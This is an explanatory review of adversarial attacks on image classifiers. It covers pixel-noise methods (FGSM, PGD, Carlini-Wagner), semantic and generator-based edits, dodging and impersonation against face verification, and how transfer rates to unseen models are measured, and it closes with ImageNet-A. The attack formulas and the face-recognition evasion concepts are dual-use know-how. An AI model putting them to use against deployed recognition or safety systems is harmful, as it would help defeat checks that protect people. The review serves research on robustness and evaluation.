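# Natural adversarial examples made by semantic image edits, and whether they fool classifiers they were not made for

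## Background: classifiers, image generators and how transfer is counted

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong and people get right, and that somebody built or picked out for that reason. The best-known kind is a photograph with faint computed noise laid over it: people see no difference, and the model's answer changes. Natural adversarial examples need no such noise. Something visible and ordinary has changed instead. The woman in the portrait now wears glasses, or the dog stands on snow where there used to be grass. A change of this sort, one that people can put into words, is a semantic edit. (Researchers use the word "natural" in several competing senses.)

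Such an edit usually comes from a search against one particular model. The search tries many edits and keeps those that make the model give a wrong answer, so the model's errors on the resulting images are expected. Testing the same images on models that played no part in the search is more informative. If those models fail too, the edit may exploit a weakness that many models share, and if they don't, it probably exploits a quirk of the original model. Researchers call this carrying over of errors to other models "transfer", and it is easy to measure badly.

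### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The classifier turns these into one score for each class it can predict, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The function contains millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them little by little to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the scores are from the correct answers on a large set of labelled images.

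A useful summary of where an image stands is the margin that Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use to guide their search. Write F_c(x) for the score of class c on image x, and y for the true label, the answer that people would give. Then the margin is

J(x) = (highest F_c(x) among the wrong classes c) − F_y(x).

The classifier is right when the margin is negative and wrong when it is positive. Images with a margin of exactly zero form the decision boundary. For example, if a gender classifier gives a woman's portrait 0.7 for "female" and 0.3 for "male", the margin is −0.4. If an edit shifts the scores to 0.45 and 0.55, the margin becomes 0.1 and the portrait has crossed the boundary, even though people would still see a woman.

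Finding such a crossing by trial and error would take a very long time in 150,528 dimensions, so an attack can use the gradient instead. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. One pass of calculation through the network gives all the slopes. This requires access to the network's internals, and an attack with that access is called white-box. A black-box attack has access to the outputs at most. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker can read the scores, can read only the final label, or never contacts the model and relies on images made with a different one.

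### The pixel-noise attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r a wrong label chosen in advance. They could not compute this change exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The method succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the changed images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

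Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. No pixel value may move by more than a small amount ε (epsilon), and within that limit the attacker raises the loss as far as possible. Common limits are 16/255 and 4/255, that is, 16 or 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in each colour. Three attacks come up constantly:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).
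- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limit, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each step pulls any value that has strayed too far back inside.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sets no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that vanishes once the wrong class has the top score.

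Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes can fool a classifier because neural networks behave largely linearly. In a linear function, the effects of separate inputs add up. If each of n pixel values moves by ε in whichever direction harms the classification, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the n slopes. With n above a hundred thousand, that sum can be large even if every slope is tiny.

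The limit ε also guarantees that the true label stays the same, since people cannot tell the changed image from the original. Semantic edits have no such guarantee, so people have to check the labels. After enough changes to a woman's portrait, for example, people may start to answer "male", and a classifier that gives the same answer is then correct. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to label their images. Five workers labelled each image, with a button for pictures that seemed to belong to no class, and the majority vote was taken as the true label. On ordinary handwritten digits, the vote matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time.

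### Generators and editors

Adding glasses to a photo of a face changes thousands of pixels together, in a pattern that fits the head and the light. Pixel gradients do not produce such a pattern, and most combinations of pixel changes look like static. A search for semantic edits therefore needs a generator, a model that produces plausible images from a more compact input. The search varies that input instead of changing pixels directly.

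The oldest common type of image generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks together. The generator g takes a latent code z, a list of random numbers, and returns an image g(z). The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart and the generator to make that harder. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) After training, each latent code stands for an image, and small changes to the code usually make small changes to the image. Moving the code in a particular direction may make a change that is easy to name, such as adding a smile. Song, Kushman and colleagues used a version with labels, written g(z, y), which also takes the desired class y as input. Because the generator and classifier are both networks, one can compute the gradient of the classifier's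 score with respect to the latent code. The argument about many small effects adding up applies to the entries of the code much as it does to pixels.

An attribute-conditioned face editor takes an existing photograph and a list of attribute settings (glasses on, hair blond, smile off), and produces the same face with those settings. Such editors learn from large sets of labelled faces, and they also learn which features tend to occur together in those faces. If the people with glasses in the training photographs are older on average, a request for glasses may also add wrinkles, and a classifier that fails on the result may have failed because of the wrinkles.

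Much of this work has since switched to diffusion models. A diffusion model is trained to remove a little of the noise added to images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and repeats the removal over many steps. A text description or a classifier's gradient can steer every step. Editing a given photograph also requires inversion, which runs the process backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. The changes then start from that noise. Song, Go and Jung describe attacks of both kinds. DiffAttack inverts an existing image and alters the result, while AdvDiff generates new images under a classifier's guidance.

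Text-instructed editors are the newest type. They take an image x and an instruction p in ordinary language, such as "put the dog on a snowy street", and return the edited image G(x, p). Song, Go and Jung use a recent one, FLUX.2 [klein]. With these editors, the search is over instructions and needs no gradient. One tries an instruction, checks the classifier's scores for the edited image, and tries another.

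### Faces, objects and identities

Most of the experiments use photographs from two datasets, CelebA and ImageNet. CelebA has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attribute labels such as smiling, eyeglasses, pale skin and male. Researchers can use the same labels to train a face editor and to define the task of the classifier under attack. Song, Kushman and colleagues, for instance, sorted the faces into female and male and attacked a gender classifier. ImageNet covers animals and everyday objects, and its benchmark version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs. Attack studies often use a smaller "ImageNet-compatible" set of 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences.

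Classifying a face is a different task from verifying an identity. A gender classifier takes one photograph and picks from a fixed list of answers. A verification system, such as the one that unlocks a phone, takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It cannot have a class for each person, since most of the people it will be used on were never in its training data. A network e instead turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding, and training arranges matters so that two pictures of one person get embeddings close together and pictures of different people get embeddings far apart. The system then accepts a pair if

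distance between e(x₁) and e(x₂) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. A low threshold keeps strangers out at the price of rejecting more rightful owners.

An edit can therefore cause two kinds of error. It can push a photograph further than τ from other photographs of the same person, which is called dodging, or bring it within τ of someone else's, which is called impersonation. Whether an edit counts as a success depends on τ. Suppose an edit increases the distance between two pictures of the same man from 0.8 to 1.1. It then fools a system with a threshold of 1.0 but not one with a threshold of 1.2, and the only difference may be that the first system is stricter. A transfer rate between recognition systems means little without each system's threshold and its error rate on unedited pairs at that threshold.

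### Counting transfer

The source model is the model used in the search, and an unseen classifier is any model that played no part in it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the most popular measure, the transfer rate, as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the unseen classifier. Wang, Ge and colleagues instead report an attack success rate, the share of all attempted examples that a given classifier gets wrong, whether or not the source model also gets them wrong. The two measures agree when every attempt fools the source model, but can differ widely when many attempts do not. For example, if 400 of 1,000 attempts fool the source model and 120 of those 400 also fool the unseen classifier, the transfer rate is 30%, but only 12% of all attempts fool both models.

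Neither measure isolates what the search contributed. In an invented example, a search against model A produces 1,000 edited photographs that A gets wrong, and an unseen model B gets 300 of them wrong, so the raw transfer rate is 30%. But B already got 50 of the unedited photographs wrong, and it gets 220 wrong when the same kind of edit is applied to them at random, with no search.

| Version of the 1,000 photographs | B gets wrong | Increase | Source of the increase |
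|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 50 | 5 points | old errors |
| Random edits of the same kind | 220 | 17 points | editing as such |
| Edits found by searching against A | 300 | 8 points | the search |

Only the last 8 points are evidence that B shares A's particular weakness. The 17 points may still be worrying, since they mean that B does badly on edits of this kind, but they are not evidence that a search on A helps anyone to attack B.

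The subtraction is valid only if the random edits match the searched ones in strength as well as in kind, because a search that drifts towards heavier edits will raise B's errors for that reason alone. The random edits must also start from the same 1,000 photographs. Searches tend to succeed on borderline pictures, which are harder for every classifier, so a baseline from a fresh sample would be too low. With 1,000 images, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 2 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error would be about 6 points with only 100 images, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

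Baselines of this sort date from the earliest work on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained several small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, made noise examples for each network and tested them on all the others. One simple linear classifier was wrong on 21.1% of the examples made for a network with two hidden layers, but it was already wrong on 21.2% of the unaltered digits, so this result shows no transfer. Another linear classifier was wrong on 28.9% of the same examples, less than eight points more, yet this result shows a great deal of transfer. That classifier was wrong on only 6.7% of the unaltered digits and on 5.0% after random noise of a larger size, so nearly all of the increase came from the search for adversarial noise.

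Another approach is to exclude images that the models already misclassify before the attack. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every model under test classifies correctly, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, do the same with 500 images. The drawback is that the resulting rates hold for easy images. The results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues also show that an attack can reliably fool its source model but rarely fool others. PGD noise with ε at 16/255, made on ResNet-50 (a widely used network), fools ResNet-50 every time but fools three unseen networks of other designs only 6.2% of the time on average.

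The filter does not account for damage from the alteration itself. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that noise at 16/255 can spoil an image for any classifier, so they prefer a limit of 4/255. At the lower limit, the most transferable attack they tried from ResNet-50 fools unseen models 14.3% of the time, down from 71.9%, but still fools ResNet-50 96.4% of the time. The drop gives their suspicion some support, but smaller noise weakens both the searched pattern and the general damage, so the drop does not show how much each contributed to the 71.9%. Random noise of equal size is a more direct test.

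For generated images, the matching control is a set of images from the same generator that were not selected to fool any classifier. In an MNIST test by Song, Kushman and colleagues, an ordinary classifier is right on 99.3% of unaltered digits and 92.7% of digits generated to fool a different classifier, a drop of 6.6 points. They don't report its accuracy on digits generated without the search for fooling images, so some of the drop may be due to how the generator draws digits.

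Some averages also include the source model, which can inflate them. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a repeated form of FGSM has an average success rate of 27.7% over thirteen models and defences. One of the thirteen is the source model, at 99.6%, and without it the average is 21.7%. Some of the remaining successes are probably errors the models would make without an attack. One defence in the benchmark, a network whose training data included adversarial examples, gets 39.7% of the attacked images wrong, and 40.6% when a momentum term is added to the attack. The same addition raises the rate on VGG-16, an undefended network, from 36.5% to 57.9%. Since the defence's error rate barely changes under the stronger attack, it looks like the rate the defence would have without any attack.

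The meaning of a transfer rate depends on the number of classes. In a two-class task with equal numbers of each class, such as telling female faces from male ones, a classifier that guesses is wrong half the time. An edit that wiped out every useful feature of the face would therefore have a transfer rate of about 50% without pushing the unseen classifier toward either class. Two classes also rule out a stricter test that ImageNet allows, which counts only one specific wrong answer as a success, because any two models that are wrong about an image must give the same wrong answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran that test on ImageNet with noise at 16/255, and PGD's average rate on unseen networks fell from 6.2% to zero.

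An unseen classifier may also share training data with the classifier the examples were made for. Song, Kushman and colleagues limit their claim to classifiers trained on the same dataset, and Szegedy and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half of the MNIST training images and a third network on the other half. Examples made for one of the first two fooled the other 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time, even though the third had the same design as the network they were made for. When the examples were made for the other network of the pair, the rates were 6.25% and 5.1%. All three networks were wrong on about 2% of unaltered test digits. Shared training data can evidently inflate transfer a good deal, but the effect is too inconsistent to correct for afterwards. This is a persistent concern with faces, where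 the gender classifier under attack, the unseen classifier and the image editor may all have been trained on CelebA.

A transfer rate is sometimes low because the target classifier is hard to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made PGD noise at 4/255 on one adversarially trained network and tested it on another, ViT-B. The noise fooled ViT-B 8.4% of the time. Even noise made directly on ViT-B, with full access to its internals, fooled it only 42.0% of the time, so the transferred noise was a fifth as successful.

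## What makes an adversarial example natural

Researchers call an adversarial example "natural" for at least four reasons, and an image that meets one of these criteria often fails the others. Two experiments on "natural" examples may therefore have tested very different images, such as unedited photographs and digits produced by a generative model.

### Four uses of the word

Write f(x) for the classifier's answer on an image x, and o(x) for the answer people would give.

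In its strictest use, "natural" covers only unedited photographs that the classifier gets wrong, so finding examples means sorting through existing pictures. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, treating natural adversarial examples as another name for ordinary test errors. One of its examples is a shark lying on sand, which a classifier may get wrong if it has learned to use the sea as a sign of sharks. The photographs in ImageNet-A, which were chosen because a classifier failed on them, are also natural in this sense.

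Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*) start from a given image and look for the most similar realistic image that the classifier labels differently. They don't measure similarity in pixels. Researchers often picture realistic images as a thin, curved sheet, called the data manifold, inside the space of all images. A straight step through pixel space usually leaves this sheet at once. Zhao and colleagues look for the nearest point on the sheet where the classifier's label changes.

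Song, Kushman and colleagues define an "unrestricted" adversarial example as any realistic-looking image that people can label but the classifier gets wrong. The image can be made by any method and doesn't have to start from an original image.

The last use of "natural" covers images that differ from an original only in something people can name, such as glasses or hair colour. Searches over face attributes, like the attack on gender classifiers by Joshi and colleagues (2019), rely on this sense. Hosseini and Poovendran use a very simple edit in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They shift the hue of every pixel by one amount and the colour strength by another, and leave brightness alone, so a green frog may turn purple but keeps its outline and shading. The purple frog shows that an edit people can name may still look unrealistic. Trying up to 1,000 random shifts per picture lowers a standard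 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue was enough to fool the network on more than 14% of the pictures, so some of the drop comes from recolouring alone, without any search.

### How the sets fit together

Collins and colleagues define three sets. Let I be all possible images and N the natural ones among them.

- Natural: A_N = {x in N : f(x) ≠ o(x)}
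- Noise-bounded: A_C = {x + δ : x in N, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ o(x + δ)}
- Unrestricted: A_U = {x in I : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

They conclude that A_N ⊆ A_C ⊆ A_U. Untouched photographs belong to the noise-bounded set because its definition sets a maximum for the noise δ but no minimum, so δ may be zero. The definition also does not require the classifier to have labeled the original correctly, so a photograph that it misclassifies with no noise added still counts.

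The definition of a pixel-noise example by Song and colleagues rules this out. It requires a test image x′ within ε of x such that

f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

A misclassified photograph can't serve as its own x′, because the classifier must be right about x′ and wrong about the adversarial example. The photograph counts as a noise-bounded example only if the test set happens to contain a near-duplicate that the classifier gets right. Noise-bounded examples are still a subset of unrestricted ones, but this requirement excludes almost all ordinary test errors from the noise-bounded set. Requiring x′ to be classified correctly therefore affects whether a classifier's existing errors count as successes of the attack.

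The two teams also differ on which images have a true label. Collins and colleagues define o as a perfect human who assigns a class to every possible image, including pure static. Song and colleagues define o only on images that look realistic to people, so static can't be an adversarial example under their definition.

Nearest realistic images and nameable edits both belong to A_U as long as the true label stays the same. Neither group contains the other. The purple frog is a nameable edit that lies off the manifold, while a step along the manifold may change many small things at once, none of which has a name. Both kinds of change usually alter pixels by far more than ε, so they fall outside the noise-bounded set.

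### Searching for the nearest realistic image

Zhao and colleagues were the first to build a search on distance along the manifold. They train a GAN with generator G on unlabelled pictures. An ordinary GAN offers no way back from a picture to its latent code, so they train another network, the inverter I. Its loss adds two errors: the difference between a real picture x and its reconstruction G(I(x)), and the difference between a random code z and the code I(G(z)) recovered from its image. The natural adversarial example is then

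x* = G(z*), where z* is the code closest to I(x) such that f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x).

They offer two ways to find z*. The simple one draws 5,000 random codes from a thin shell around I(x), generates an image from each and classifies it. It moves outward in steps of 0.01 until a shell contains a code that changes the classifier's prediction, then keeps the closest such code. The faster procedure starts by sampling a wide range of distances. Whenever it finds a change, it shrinks the range to the distance of the closest one; when it finds none, it discards the inner half of the range and samples the rest more densely. Then it checks thin shells further in until several in a row contain no change. This takes about a quarter of the time for similar results. Either search can miss a closer code, so the distance it returns is an upper bound on the smallest distance that changes the prediction.

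Neither search needs gradients, so Zhao and colleagues could attack a random forest, a classifier built from decision trees, which has no gradients. But searching without gradients takes a very large number of queries. The codes that changed the random forest's answer on handwritten digits were 1.24 away on average. To reach that distance, the simple search would test about 620,000 images across 124 shells for each digit.

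On the digits, Zhao and colleagues compared the random forest (90.45% accuracy) with LeNet, a small neural network (98.71%). The changes make visual sense. For instance, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 makes LeNet classify it as a 3. LeNet was harder to fool than the random forest, with an average distance of 1.61, and fooling it took the larger change for 78 of 100 test digits. Across 80 classifiers of different sizes and training, accuracy and average distance rose together. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose using the distance to rank classifiers without labelled data.

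Another experiment used 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs of churches and towers, with a classifier that was right 71.3% of the time. To change the classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and made a tree into a tower. In the other direction, it turned a woman standing near the Eiffel Tower into a building.

These pictures show a weakness in the definition, which compares the classifier's answers on the old and new images without using the true label. If the classifier was wrong about the original, the first change of answer may correct the mistake, yet the new image would still count as adversarial. Hosseini and Poovendran's formula makes the same comparison. They remark that misclassified clean images are adversarial examples with zero perturbation, but an unchanged image cannot satisfy their formula, which requires the classifier's answer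 to change.

The change can also alter the label people would give the image. Even with a perfect classifier, the search would return the nearest image that really belongs to another class. Better classifiers come closer to this case, so the link between accuracy and distance probably arises partly because they fail only near the point where people would change their answer too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the class stays the same under small changes, and that some of their larger changes do seem to alter it. Their pilot study could not show how many did, because it did not ask people which digit they saw. For 20 digits, 13 people judged whether the results looked handwritten (88% yes for the random forest, 71% for LeNet) and which of the two was closer to the original (87% chose the random forest's). Hosseini and Poovendran exclude these images from their own definition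 because the class may have changed.

### Hard cases

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. After the edit, most people must still choose that label, the classifier must choose a different one, and people must rate the edited image as likely to be unmodified as the original, within a tolerance Δ.

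If an edit makes a church look like a tower, the image fails the condition on labels. It may fail even before the edit, because many churches have towers and a photograph of such a church has two defensible labels. Generated images can have the same problem. Collins and colleagues use prompts that name two classes to steer their generator towards the overlap between them, and a classifier that labels a picture of a burger with a banana as "banana" is not clearly wrong. To avoid such cases, Fazlija and colleagues hand-picked 2,966 test photographs that each show a single ImageNet object.

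A realistic generated face can carry invisible noise. Song and colleagues make such images on purpose in a variant of their attack, which changes each pixel of the generator's output by at most ε. People label the result confidently and the classifier gets it wrong, so it counts as an unrestricted adversarial example. But it contains no edit that anyone could name, and the noise alone may cause the error. In their digit test, the noise lowered the accuracy of a network the attack was not made for from 92.7% to 73.8%. Such noise can also appear unintentionally. Collins and colleagues generated pictures with and without a classifier's gradient steering the diffusion model, and the difference was a faint noise pattern. Their comparison is a useful control for any generated example. If the classifier labels the unsteered image correctly and the two images look the same, the attack is a pixel-noise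 attack on a synthetic photograph.

A face with ugly artefacts is not an adversarial example if the classifier gets it right, but quality scores often include such failed attempts in the average. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on 780 images each, where success meant one particular wrong answer. Natural Color Fool, which repaints parts of a photograph, succeeded on the source model with only nine images, so its poor quality scores mostly describe failed attempts. When the classifier does get an ugly image wrong, the artefacts may be the cause. Collins and colleagues think artefacts inflated their success rate against one large network.

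Gender labels can themselves be ambiguous. Song and colleagues chose gender classification because they considered it less ambiguous for online workers than many other tasks, which is probably true for most celebrity portraits. But some faces look androgynous, and a photo can't show how a person identifies. A majority vote hides this ambiguity. If 60% of people would answer "female" for a face, a panel of five will still return "male" about 32% of the time. An edit can also lower agreement from 95% to 55% without changing the most common answer. The edited image then meets the label condition in *SCOOTER*, even though almost half of all people would agree with the classifier's "error". Publishing the vote shares along with the winning label would reveal such cases.

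### Newer definitions of closeness

Since 2024 several teams have tried to define closeness in meaning directly. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat the attack as drawing samples from a product of two probability distributions:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x).

The victim distribution p_vic is high where the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. The distance distribution p_dis is high near the original image. Measuring closeness by squared pixel distance makes p_dis a Gaussian centred on the original. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace this Gaussian with a generative model. They either train the model on many rotated, shifted and stretched copies of the image or fine-tune a large pretrained model on the one image. Training on the copies encodes a person's judgement that these changes preserve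 meaning.

They then compared attacks on handwritten digits, tuning each so that people still saw the original digit about 90% of the time, which makes the comparison fairer than most. On an unseen network with ordinary training, their learned-distance attack succeeded 24.3% of the time and PGD 10.2%. Annotators no longer saw the original digit in 11.6% of PGD's images, so those images could account for all of PGD's successes, with no transfer. The share for the learned-distance attack was 7.4%, too small to explain its 24.3% success rate.

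Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues widen p_dis from one image to a concept, represented by a set of pictures, such as 30 generated views of one particular corgi. The attack may then produce the same dog in a new pose or place. A concept can be as narrow as a single photograph or as broad as "corgi", and at the broad end the definition comes close to the unrestricted examples of Song and colleagues. Widening p_dis raised success on the source model from 59.2% to 97.8%, and the share of images in which people recognised the same item from 80.4% to 96.5%. Transfer did not improve, since across five unseen networks with ordinary training, the chosen wrong class was among the top five answers 2.3% of the time on average, against 2.7% for the single-image version. For these results, the team drew ten samples and kept one that only just fooled the source model. Keeping the most confidently misclassified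 sample instead raised the average transfer rate to 6.7%, but people then recognised the item in only 88.1% of images.

Another option is to measure closeness in meaning with a second model. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper about text, counts a paraphrase as close if its embedding in a proxy model lies within a radius η of the original's. The attacker looks within that radius for the paraphrase that moves the target model's embedding furthest. This is easy to compute, but it treats texts as having the same meaning whenever they have similar embeddings in the proxy, and those embeddings are sometimes wrong.

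A compromise like this is hard to avoid. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a paradox in which a definition precise enough to identify every adversarial example would also be a perfect defence. To check whether f(x) ≠ o(x), a program would have to know o(x), and it could then replace the classifier. Every automatic test of naturalness is therefore a proxy for human judgment.

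### Measuring naturalness

Having people vote on an image's label, as Song and colleagues did, is the most direct way to check that the true label hasn't changed. The vote is a poor measure of realism, since most people would label a purple frog correctly.

A spot-the-fake test measures realism instead. Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a random real one and asked workers to pick the synthetic image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers picked out the generated digits 76.8% of the time, and PGD digits with a similar attack success rate 92.9% of the time. The test misses label changes, because a church that has been turned into a convincing tower would pass. A study that finds no difference between real and altered images may also have been too small to detect one.

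Fazlija and colleagues therefore required evidence that the true difference in ratings was smaller than a margin they set in advance, 0.2 points on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Their 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. SemanticAdv is Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift, and AdvPP is the method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik.

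| Attack | Fools source model | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Fréchet distance | GPT-4o rates as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1329 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1865 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 | 61.4% |

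All six attacks failed by a wide margin. Even for AdvPP the gap was 1.11 points, and part of it came from participants growing suspicious of the real photographs. The test was severe, though, because participants had just practised on edited pictures and were looking for signs of editing. The source model was also adversarially trained, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would require.

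The most common automatic measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares two sets of images. A trained network turns every image into a list of features, and one computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the features in each set. The distance is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

A low value means that the sets are alike on average. It doesn't show whether any single image is natural or correctly labeled, and it depends on the reference set. Collins and colleagues ran their attack on one source model, targeting either random wrong classes or similar ones. The images with similar targets were closer to ordinary ImageNet photographs (51.4 against 66.5), but those with random targets were closer to ImageNet-A (77.3 against 95.9).

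Fazlija and colleagues used a version of the Fréchet distance with a newer feature network, and it ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings of the altered images. They reasonably conclude that such measures can't replace human judges, but the perfect reversal may be partly due to sample size. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. The kernel distance, which does not have this bias, put SemanticAdv and AdvPP first. Its ranking still differed from people's ratings on ACA, which it placed fifth.

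Perceptual similarity measures compare each altered image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 such measures, and even the best rarely reached a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings. These measures also score semantic edits poorly, because a new background lowers similarity even when it looks real. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. Natural Color Fool had the highest CLIP score of all the attacks (0.87), yet people recognised the same item in only 18.6% of its images. Annotators were told to answer "no" if a clear colour difference affected recognition, which may have widened that gap.

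A multimodal model can also judge whether images look natural. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, much the same instructions as their human participants. This cost at most $4.90 per attack, compared with about £215 for the participants. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real, and its ratings matched people's on four of the attacks. It flagged fewer than a third of the images altered by AdvPP, the most convincing attack, although people's average rating for them was on the "modified" side. A judge that fails on the subtlest images will favour attacks that exploit its weaknesses. Newer models may do better, but their ratings would also need to be compared with people's.

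None of these measures predicts transfer. Fazlija and colleagues also tested the altered images on four other networks and found almost no correlation between how realistic people judged the images to be and how many of the networks each image fooled.

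## Images selected because a classifier gets them wrong

The simplest way to find natural adversarial examples is to run a classifier over a large number of unedited pictures and keep those it gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtration. The classifier used as the filter is the source model. Because every image in the final set fools it, the transfer rate is the share of the set that an unseen classifier also gets wrong.

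### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, the best-known set of this kind. They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist, a site where people upload and label pictures of wildlife. They avoided search engines, which rank pictures with neural networks and might already have hidden the ones that such networks misclassify.

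Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, running each on ten crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times. They then picked images by hand to make sure each was a good picture of a single class. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, cut these to 8,925 with a basic filter and then to a shortlist of 1,452, and kept 80, though they could have kept hundreds more. The whole set has 7,500 images.

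About one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs ended up in ImageNet-A, so accuracy on the set doesn't measure how often classifiers fail on ordinary photographs. The 15% rule also makes transfer more likely, because it removes borderline cases and leaves images that the source model gets badly wrong, and bad errors are more likely to recur in another network.

The errors recurred in other networks. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from the ResNet-50 used to select the images, got 2.16% of ImageNet-A right, roughly 90 points below its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, which got 2.17% right, so changing the design helped no more than retraining the same one. But all these networks learned from the same ImageNet training photographs, which can make them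 more likely to share errors.

Some of the 90-point drop may also come from how the photographs were collected, rather than from the filter. Hendrycks and colleagues found theirs through users' own labels and tags, while ImageNet's makers relied on search queries. Testing DenseNet-121 on a random sample of the unfiltered downloads, checked by hand in the same way, would separate the two effects.

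Hendrycks and colleagues describe several patterns in the errors:

- Networks lean on colour and texture. One called a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby.
- They use the background as a cue. Nails often appear on wood in photographs, so a wooden surface can suggest "nail", and a hummingbird feeder can suggest "hummingbird".
- They predict objects whose essential parts are missing. ResNet-50 was 99.94% confident that a candle was a jack-o'-lantern, with no pumpkin or carved face in the picture.
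- They stretch a class too far, so that shadows on the ground become sundials and thick bars become rocking chairs.
- Their answers change erratically between similar pictures. Photographs of a swimming alligator came out as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These are readings of individual pictures, and they are plausible, but a reader could often think of another explanation for the same error.

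### What raised the scores

Most changes to training made little difference. Adversarial training on pixel-noise examples lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. Adding images repainted in the textures of artworks raised accuracy by 0.13 points, although this method helps a great deal with synthetic distortions. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, was the best augmentation method and reached 7.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, or 6,000 images, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% was still below 2%.

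More training data and newer designs helped more. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.41%. Res2Net-152, a large network with redesigned internal blocks, reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. Some of this improvement may come from the filter, which keeps only images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. A network that makes as many errors as ResNet-50 overall, but on different photographs, would still score higher on ImageNet-A.

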